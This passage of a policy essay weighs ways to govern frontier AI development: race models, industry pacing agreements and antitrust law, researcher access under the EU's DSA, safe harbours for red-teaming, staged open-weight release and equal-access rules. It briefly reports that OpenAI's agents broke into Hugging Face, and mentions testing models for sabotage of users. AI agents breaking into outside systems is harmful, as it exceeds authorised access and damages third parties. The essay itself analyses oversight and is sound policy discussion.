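Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more teams, more enmity between them and more information can all increase the danger. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case they compared. In their model, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they are, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, which pushes stronger teams to do the same.

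These effects have exceptions. In the last two rows, the race is safer when teams know each other's abilities than when each knows only its own, because a team that finds it is far ahead can be careful and still expect to win. Extra teams can also lower the risk slightly when enmity is low, since the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two. Adding a third team lowers the risk from about 39% to 37.5% when e = 0.1, μ = 1 and each team knows only its own ability.

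In the formula Δ / e, openness could also affect the race in two opposite ways. If a developer has to share its technology, its competitors catch up and its lead (Δ) shrinks, which makes it less careful. But losing is less painful if the winner has to share, so enmity (e) may shrink too. If sharing halves the lead, it also has to halve enmity to leave safety unchanged. A binding promise to share the profits from advanced AI, but not the technology, could reduce enmity without narrowing the lead.

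The model leaves out much of what the two sides disagree about. It assumes one winner and one possible disaster, so it can't represent thousands of people misusing copies of a published AI system. It doesn't count a dictator winning the race with a perfectly safe AI as a disaster. In the model, safety always slows teams down, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The teams can't negotiate, and no government can stop them.

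### Agreements to slow down

By 2026, many people at the leading companies described their own situation in similar terms. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is named after a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer can therefore stop alone for a while, but a longer pause would let its competitors pass it.

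On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives.

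Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, or about 10% of its staff, 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google (2%). These shares are weak evidence of what most employees think, but the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who have considerable influence over how fast their companies move. Mowshowitz notes that SpaceX's AI business was conspicuously absent.

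*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) went further on 3 September, calling on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the framework jointly, and third parties would verify compliance. Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the main sponsors of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois respectively, signed the statement with two other state senators. According to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the call followed the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and new details of the Hugging Face break-in.

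Such an agreement is easier to make and enforce with few developers. An auditor has fewer sites to inspect, and fewer companies might defect, which matters because a breach by any one of them could restart the race. If each developer independently had a 95% chance of complying, there would be a 77% chance that all members of a group of five complied, but only a 36% chance for a group of 20.

Open weights make a pause in AI development harder, because anyone with enough chips can keep improving a published model while the large developers wait. Even a complete pause by American companies alone would gain little time, because open Chinese models, at their current lag, could catch up within a few months. Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

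### What antitrust law allows

The same agreement could protect a cartel. If the leading developers all slow down, they can sell their current models for longer and spend less on new ones, while their customers wait longer for better products. A general slowdown also tends to preserve the existing ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

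Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks much like an agreement to limit output.

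The risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated and reduced the danger.

| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
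| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still restricts another's output |
| The developers formally agree to pause together | High, because a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
| A statute orders developers to stop at a set capability | Largely removed, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy |

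Clear commitments, verification and penalties for defection make a pause by competing developers more credible, but they also make it easier to prove that the developers agreed to restrain trade.

Safety may not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where a disaster could harm many people who never bought the product. But the litigation could take years, and a company that lost would have to pay three times the damages.

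In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei called for slower capability gains. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* that Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably that day.

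Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued all four companies, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for regulation. They will have difficulty proving an agreement, since publicly approving of an essay doesn't amount to promising to follow it.

The request for an exemption has met strong opposition. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, according to Huamani. The Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. A company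 can consistently request both, because it may want a pause now and a law later. But the companies don't need a broad exemption to discuss how to test a model. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves them more room for joint safety work than people in the debate suggest.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as letters stating whether the Justice Department would challenge a particular plan. One expert pointed to industries' long history of using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies are already rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors,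 last issued in 2000.

Guidance would help less than the panel implies. Companies would learn what federal officials intend to do, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. The subscribers could have brought their September case even if the Justice Department had approved the companies' conversations.

The state lawmakers' letter gives no antitrust protection either. A state can exempt private conduct from federal antitrust law only through a clearly stated policy that it actively supervises. Legislators who want a pacing agreement would therefore do better to write the conditions for a pause into law and let officials decide when those conditions apply. Amodei moved in this direction in November by proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

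### Howard's 2026 proposal

In a thread on X, Jeremy Howard, whose 2023 essay opposed licensing, suggested a different way to slow the race. The company with the top-ranked model would have to agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard says this would stop the frontier from advancing and prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. Willison (2026) reproduced the main post on 10 June.

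He wants to open up AI research as much as possible rather than slow it. He argues that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should start by restricting itself. He accuses Anthropic of doing the opposite by using its top model for frontier research and saying it would sabotage others who tried to do the same.

The proposal is a good test of sincerity, but it wouldn't stop frontier AI from advancing. A competitor could use the top model to build a better one and take the lead. The rule would then apply to that competitor, and the former leader could use the new model to overtake it. The companies might take turns in the lead without slowing down. The leader could also continue its research with its second-best model.

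The rule would work better as a limit on how far ahead one company can get. Even then, a developer could avoid it by keeping its best model unranked and using it only internally. Enforcement would require someone to test unreleased models and check what the leading company's researchers were using, so the proposal depends on the kind of inspection that accountability laws are only starting to require.

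*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that once a developer starts using a model internally, it should have to offer the same model to researchers at other laboratories. The developer could keep using the model, but would gain less of an advantage from AI that improves AI. Companies currently guard that advantage. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's programming tool before the launch of GPT-5.

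Neither proposal requires anyone to publish weights, so the developer could still monitor its competitors' use of the model and cut off misuse. The proposals would spread power among the few companies able to do frontier research, but would do little for the online shop or the public.

### A publicly supported research commons

Konwinski wants more people to be able to do frontier research. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and he doesn't support openness regardless of the risks. He instead proposes a research commons, a shared institution that would give scientists from universities and companies frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it.

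He compares this with the early internet, where shared protocols let people build new products without permission from a telephone or computer company. He also thinks it would improve safety, because researchers outside the leading companies could find mistakes and pursue methods those companies neglect.

The commons avoids some problems of a release mandate because it takes nothing from existing developers and can choose what to publish. Switzerland's Apertus shows that public institutions can build and release a complete model, though not one at the frontier. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons won't match the budgets of the largest companies. The commons could still train independent experts for regulators and auditors to hire, and do safety research that has no commercial value.

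The computing power would be expensive, and Konwinski doesn't explain who would decide which scientists could use it or whether to publish a dangerous result. If the commons produced a model that could help someone make a weapon, its managers would face the same choice as a private developer and would presumably need the same testing and security duties. The commons would also add a competitor to the race, which the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggests could increase the risk. The danger would be smaller if the commons shared its safety research and didn't try to finish first.

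### Limits on a government's own power

Governments can abuse AI too, for example by automating surveillance or replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. Neither design does much to prevent this.

Open weights give a government's opponents tools that the government can't easily switch off. A journalist can run a small model on her own computer without sending her notes to a company that might receive a court order. But the government can download the same model, and it usually has more chips and more data about its citizens. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them.

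A closed developer can refuse to serve a government or limit how the government uses its model. This is a real check on government power, but it depends on the company's principles and on how badly the company needs the government's business or goodwill. It also lets executives block decisions by elected officials, including legitimate ones.

Accountability duties give a government more information about frontier models and more power over the companies that build them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to have the legal power to block dangerous deployments. Officials could use that power to stop a model that helps people make weapons, but they could also use it to threaten a company whose chatbot criticised the president. Legislators can reduce the risk of such abuse by defining the grounds for a block narrowly,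 requiring officials to publish their reasons, and letting the company appeal to a court quickly.

These safeguards limit how a government treats developers but not how it uses AI itself. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois impose their duties on companies that train large models, not on police forces or armies that buy access to them. Limiting a government's own use takes other rules, such as ones that require warrants for AI surveillance, keep people legally responsible for decisions to use force, and give legislators and courts access to records of what the systems did.

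## Combining openness with accountability

A law can combine openness with accountability by giving particular outsiders access to parts of a developer's work, widening public access as evidence of safety accumulates, or requiring the developer to sell access on equal terms. All three approaches leave the model's weights with the developer at first, so a regulator can usually reverse a bad decision to grant access.

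### Access for auditors, regulators and researchers

Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses to help anyone attack a hospital. To check this, an auditor needs the developer's internal test records. A researcher who tries to get around the refusals needs an account that the developer won't close. A researcher who studies whether retraining removes the refusals needs to work with the model's weights, but can do this on the developer's machines without taking a copy.

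Illinois will give auditors access to documents, and the EU can test models itself. Independent researchers have far fewer rights. The closest precedent for giving them access is in a law written for online platforms, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), whose Article 40 covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) explain that researchers can get data already visible on a platform if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. To get internal data, they must also belong to a research institution, study a "systemic risk" such as harm to elections or public health, and promise to publish their results free of charge.

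A request for internal data goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies to the regulator in her own country or in the country where the platform is based.
2. The regulator where the platform is based decides, normally within 80 working days, whether to order access.
3. That regulator also chooses the means. It can have the platform send the data, or make the researcher work in a secure system that the data never leave. The platform may suggest conditions, but the European Commission's detailed rules say the suggestions don't bind the regulator.
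4. The platform can ask for changes. Its commercial interests may justify tighter security but not an automatic refusal. The platform can also ask for mediation, but the regulator doesn't have to take part and keeps the final decision.
5. The regulator monitors the researcher and can withdraw access at any time, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

Under this procedure, a company can't choose its own examiners, which is a clear improvement on voluntary access. But the procedure has been very slow. The Irish regulator, which supervises most of the platforms, surveyed researchers in September 2025, and 103 of them planned a total of 602 applications in the first year (Mason Hayes & Curran, *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*). Applications opened that October. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable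 on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026), and no researcher had obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Regulators had still approved nobody in mid-September, according to an account of a conference talk (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

One team applied on the first day for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe how the application failed five of seven criteria. The researchers worked full time at two universities but couldn't prove it because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority. They accept that data this sensitive need strict safeguards, and they advise universities to involve lawyers and security staff from the start. *Research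 Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) likewise reports legal, technical and organisational barriers.

Article 40 will soon reach a leading AI developer. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, with duties starting in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, but that it isn't clear how far the duties cover ordinary conversations that don't search the web. Researchers could ask how ChatGPT chooses the news sites it cites, much as the non-profit AlgorithmWatch set out to do for Google's AI summaries in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*

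Article 40 covers designated services, so it wouldn't help a researcher examine a model that OpenAI used only internally. The timetable is also a poor fit for AI, because eighty working days is about four months, and a developer may have replaced the model before a researcher can study it.

### Legal protection for testing

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they follow set conditions. For AI testing, it would let researchers look for dangerous behaviour without first asking the developer. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven leading developers' policies and found that none fully protected such work. Terms of service often forbid it, and companies have suspended researchers who reported flaws. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Meta and Anthropic reserved the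 sole right to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting researchers from both lawsuits and account suspensions. A researcher who can't be sued still can't continue her work if the developer closes her account. To be protected, researchers would have to follow published testing rules. Someone would check their compliance afterwards if there were a dispute, so they wouldn't have to wait for approval as they do under Article 40. But they would have only an ordinary customer's access, so they could show that Corvane's model helps attackers but not that Corvane already knew.

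In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with security researchers, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI testing. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) notes that the safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The online shop could therefore promise not to sue people who test its chatbot, but it couldn't stop the model's developer from closing the testers' accounts.

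The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that Congress create a legal safe harbour through the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. In August 2026, disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, published *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, which found no safe harbour in any of the ten bills, including the four that are now law. The US Justice Department tells prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers, but the policy gives researchers no right they can enforce in court.

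### Release that depends on testing

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, proposes opening a model gradually. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes several kinds of access, and the company would widen access only when the evidence supported it.

| Access | Recipients | Purpose | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
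| Early use through an API | Selected defenders | Find and fix weaknesses before attackers do | Access |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Vetted defenders | Build tools that detect or block attacks | Access and the adapted model |
| Direct study of the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Find how safeguards fail and what the model can do without them | Access, unless researchers have a copy |
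| Monitored public use | Everyone | See how people misuse the model | Access |
| Published weights | Everyone | Let people run, change and study the model independently | Nothing |

A model might never reach the last row. It might also become safer to publish, for example if hospitals fix the flaws it can exploit.

Thinking Machines tested its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, before deciding to publish them. Staff checked for dangerous knowledge and harmful behaviour. Four outside organisations looked for problems such as help with weapons or attempts by the model to sabotage its users. The company also retrained both models to comply with harmful requests, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. It concluded that the two models were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

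Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights when it launched the model on 15 July 2026 but held back Inkling-Small's until testing was finished, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Inkling therefore seems to have skipped the period of monitored public use. That was defensible for a model well behind the frontier, but the launch did little to test the gradual approach as a result.

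Thinking Machines made these decisions itself, and it has a commercial interest in the middle stages because it sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker. It also admits that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify expanding access, what should stop the expansion, or how to measure whether society is ready. Its comparison with existing open models can miss the gradual build-up of risk that OpenAI's researchers warned about.

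A law could give these decisions to an independent body. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests stricter conditions for more capable models and eventually restricting some weights to verified users. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would also fit such a system.

Any test will make mistakes. Suppose evaluators assess 100 models, of which 10 are too dangerous to publish. If the test catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly fails 18 of the 90 safe models, developers can publish 73 models, including one of the dangerous ones. Evaluators can retest the 18 safe models later, but nobody can recall the dangerous model once it is published. This is a good reason to make the test strict and retest failed models regularly.

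If passing a safety evaluation permits release, a developer that wants to publish its model will try to make it look safe. But if passing compels release, a developer that wants to keep its model closed will try to make it look dangerous. An evaluator therefore has to watch for opposite kinds of cheating under the two laws, and the developer should not choose the evaluator under either.

A third possibility is to reward release without requiring it. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024), a consumer advocacy group's submission to the US government, proposed extra oversight for closed systems and a safe harbour for open models that go through testing and certification. The protection would be worth most to small developers that can't afford a lawsuit. But if the certifier missed a danger, people harmed by the model could find it harder to get compensation.

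### Rules borrowed from railways and telephones

American law has long limited companies that control essential infrastructure and compete with their own customers. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods from companies they had a stake in, because the railways might favour those companies over other shippers. Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, want to apply similar rules to AI.

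One rule, equal access, would require a company to serve all customers, with limited exceptions, at published prices that apply equally to everyone. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest this for models and APIs as well as for chips and cloud computing. The other, structural separation, would forbid a company to own businesses at two levels of the supply chain. They propose it mainly for cloud companies, which would sell computing power much as a utility sells electricity and would not develop their own models or applications.

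A regulator enforcing equal access would look at published prices, complaints and the company's accounts. Published prices alone aren't enough. Suppose Corvane charges every outside customer $10 per million tokens and sells its own programming assistant for $100 a month. If a typical subscriber uses 12 million tokens a month, a rival would have to pay Corvane $120 to offer the same service. Corvane treats all its customers equally, but none of them can compete with it. To prevent this, the regulator could require that

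price of Corvane's assistant ≥ (API price × tokens used) + other costs of providing the assistant

If the other costs were $15 a month, the assistant would have to cost at least $135. But Corvane knows its costs and subscribers better than the regulator does, so it could dispute both numbers.

Separation avoids this calculation, because Corvane couldn't sell an assistant at all. Narechania and Sitaraman think equal access may be second-best for this reason. A regulator can easily see whether a company is in a forbidden business, but detecting discrimination requires audits or complaints from customers who may be afraid to offend their supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman would still combine the two rules, since a separated company could refuse some customers or charge them more.

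Access rules and separation rules both let a developer keep its weights, monitor use and fix weaknesses in its safeguards, so they are compatible with accountability duties. A regulator can revise access terms in a few months but can't easily reunite a company that has sold one of its businesses, so it should be more certain before ordering separation. Separation might also cost a developer the product revenue that pays for its next model.

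Equal access also wouldn't stop Corvane from doubling its price for everyone. The regulator could set the price itself, as it might for electricity, but AI costs change much faster.

The case for these rules is stronger for cloud computing than for models. Sitaraman revisited them in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models with far fewer resources. DeepSeek's success suggests that a newcomer can still challenge the leading models, but it did less to weaken Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which dominate the cloud market and can profit from other people's open work. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a cloud service based on the open-source database MongoDB.

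### Four problems under four regimes

The comparison below uses a simplified version of each design. The openness mandate requires developers who offer a model to the public to publish its weights on launch day. The interoperability mandate requires a common API, lets customers export their data, and lets rival products connect. The accountability regime imposes the same duties as Illinois does.

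The combination keeps the Illinois duties and adds:

- equal, published API terms and the right to export data;
- government-appointed evaluators who can examine internal models and incident records;
- a regulator with the power to suspend dangerous uses;
- a safe harbour for independent testing;
- permission to publish a powerful model's weights only after evaluators have tested a retrained version.

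| Problem | Openness | Interoperability | Accountability | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dominant provider raises prices for locked-in customers | Helps most: other hosts can sell the same model | Helps: switching is cheaper | Doesn't help | Helps: switching is cheaper and terms are equal |
| Someone uses a capable model in an attack | Makes it worse | Has little effect | Reduces the risk | Reduces it further |
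| A developer hides a serious incident | Helps little | Doesn't help | Makes hiding it illegal | Also makes it easier to discover |
| A developer uses an unreleased model unsafely | Doesn't help and may encourage it | Doesn't help | Helps if the developer breaks its own plan | Lets a regulator intervene |

Suppose Corvane raises the online shop's monthly bill from $2,000 to $3,000, while a rival still charges $2,000. If moving the chatbot to the rival's model costs $18,000, the shop needs 18 months of savings to recover it. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a common API would reduce switching costs. If a common API and exported data cut the cost to $3,000, the shop would recover it in three months, and Corvane would have more reason to keep its price down.

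An openness mandate would help even more, because the shop could move to another host without changing models. Combining openness with accountability removes this advantage for any model too dangerous to publish. Accountability rules don't help with a price increase, because it isn't a safety violation.

If criminals use Corvane's model in an attack, Corvane can't cut them off under the openness mandate, but defenders get the model too. Under an interoperability mandate, Corvane keeps control of the model, but it may need a rival's help to identify an attacker who uses the model through the rival's app.

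The accountability regime requires Corvane to assess the danger before launch and report serious incidents afterwards. If it is combined with the openness regime, independent researchers may also find weaknesses before criminals do. Neither regime stops an attacker from using an open model that someone published elsewhere.

Outsiders can find a flaw in a model by examining its published weights, but the weights don't show whether the flaw has already injured someone. That evidence is in the developer's records or with the victim. Accountability laws make it illegal to hide a reportable incident, but if a developer hides one anyway, a yearly audit may not uncover it for many months. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* notes that California must also provide a channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, but this helps only if someone outside the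 company sees what happened.

Combining openness mandates with accountability duties gives evaluators direct access to incident records. A developer determined to hide an incident could keep it out of those records, so whistleblower protection would still matter.

**Unsafe internal use.** A developer could avoid the openness mandate by keeping its best model internal, as it could under Gold's proposal. An interoperability mandate wouldn't apply either, because there would be no product for other services to connect to. The Illinois audit mainly checks whether Corvane follows its own plan, so if the plan allows a dangerous experiment, the auditor may have no grounds to object.

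Combining openness with accountability would let evaluators examine the experiment and let the regulator stop it. This would require officials with rare expertise and give them considerable power over private research, so Corvane would need a quick way to appeal.

### When a duty to control access conflicts with a duty to grant it

Suppose a hospital hires a security tester to break into its network and gives her written permission. She asks Corvane's model to help her exploit a flaw she has found. A criminal might make the same request. If one law requires Corvane to limit the risk of cyberattacks and another requires it to give security researchers access, Corvane can't tell from the request alone which law to follow.

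So far, American states have imposed only the first kind of duty, and none requires developers to block requests like hers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* infers that the laws will still give developers another reason to refuse. Safeguards on commercial models have already blocked requests from Hugging Face's investigators, who turned to an open model after the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

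Connecticut's law partly solves this by defining a cyberattack as access without permission or beyond what the permission allows. The hospital's tester is therefore not committing one, but Corvane can still refuse to help her. disclose.io suggests adding a sentence saying that the law doesn't require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is authorised to test. Corvane could point to this sentence if an auditor asked why it had helped the tester, but she still couldn't demand Corvane's help.

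A statute could give her that right and rank the two duties as follows:

1. **Immediate danger comes first.** If Corvane has specific evidence that her access is about to cause serious harm, it may suspend her at once. It must tell the regulator within a day, and the regulator must confirm or lift the suspension within five working days.
2. **Otherwise, Corvane must grant access** once she has proved her identity and the hospital has confirmed her permission.
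3. **Other concerns can change only the conditions.** Corvane may record her work or require her to use a secure system, but it can't refuse because her findings might embarrass it. The DSA treats commercial objections in a similar way.
4. **Access doesn't include a copy of the weights,** because Corvane couldn't take it back.
5. **Following these rules counts as compliance** with the duty to limit cyberattacks, even if the tester later abuses her access.

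Without the last rule, Corvane would face a penalty for helping the wrong person and might look for excuses to refuse everyone. Corvane should contact the hospital directly, since a criminal could forge a letter of permission. The statute should also let independent testers qualify without an employer or university to vouch for them, or it will exclude some people who find flaws.

A legislature might instead put control first where access can't be undone. The EU's order on search data makes Google remove identifying details before sharing any of it, although Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* argues that some vulnerabilities remain. That sequence makes sense because Google can't retrieve leaked searches, whereas Corvane can close the tester's account in seconds.
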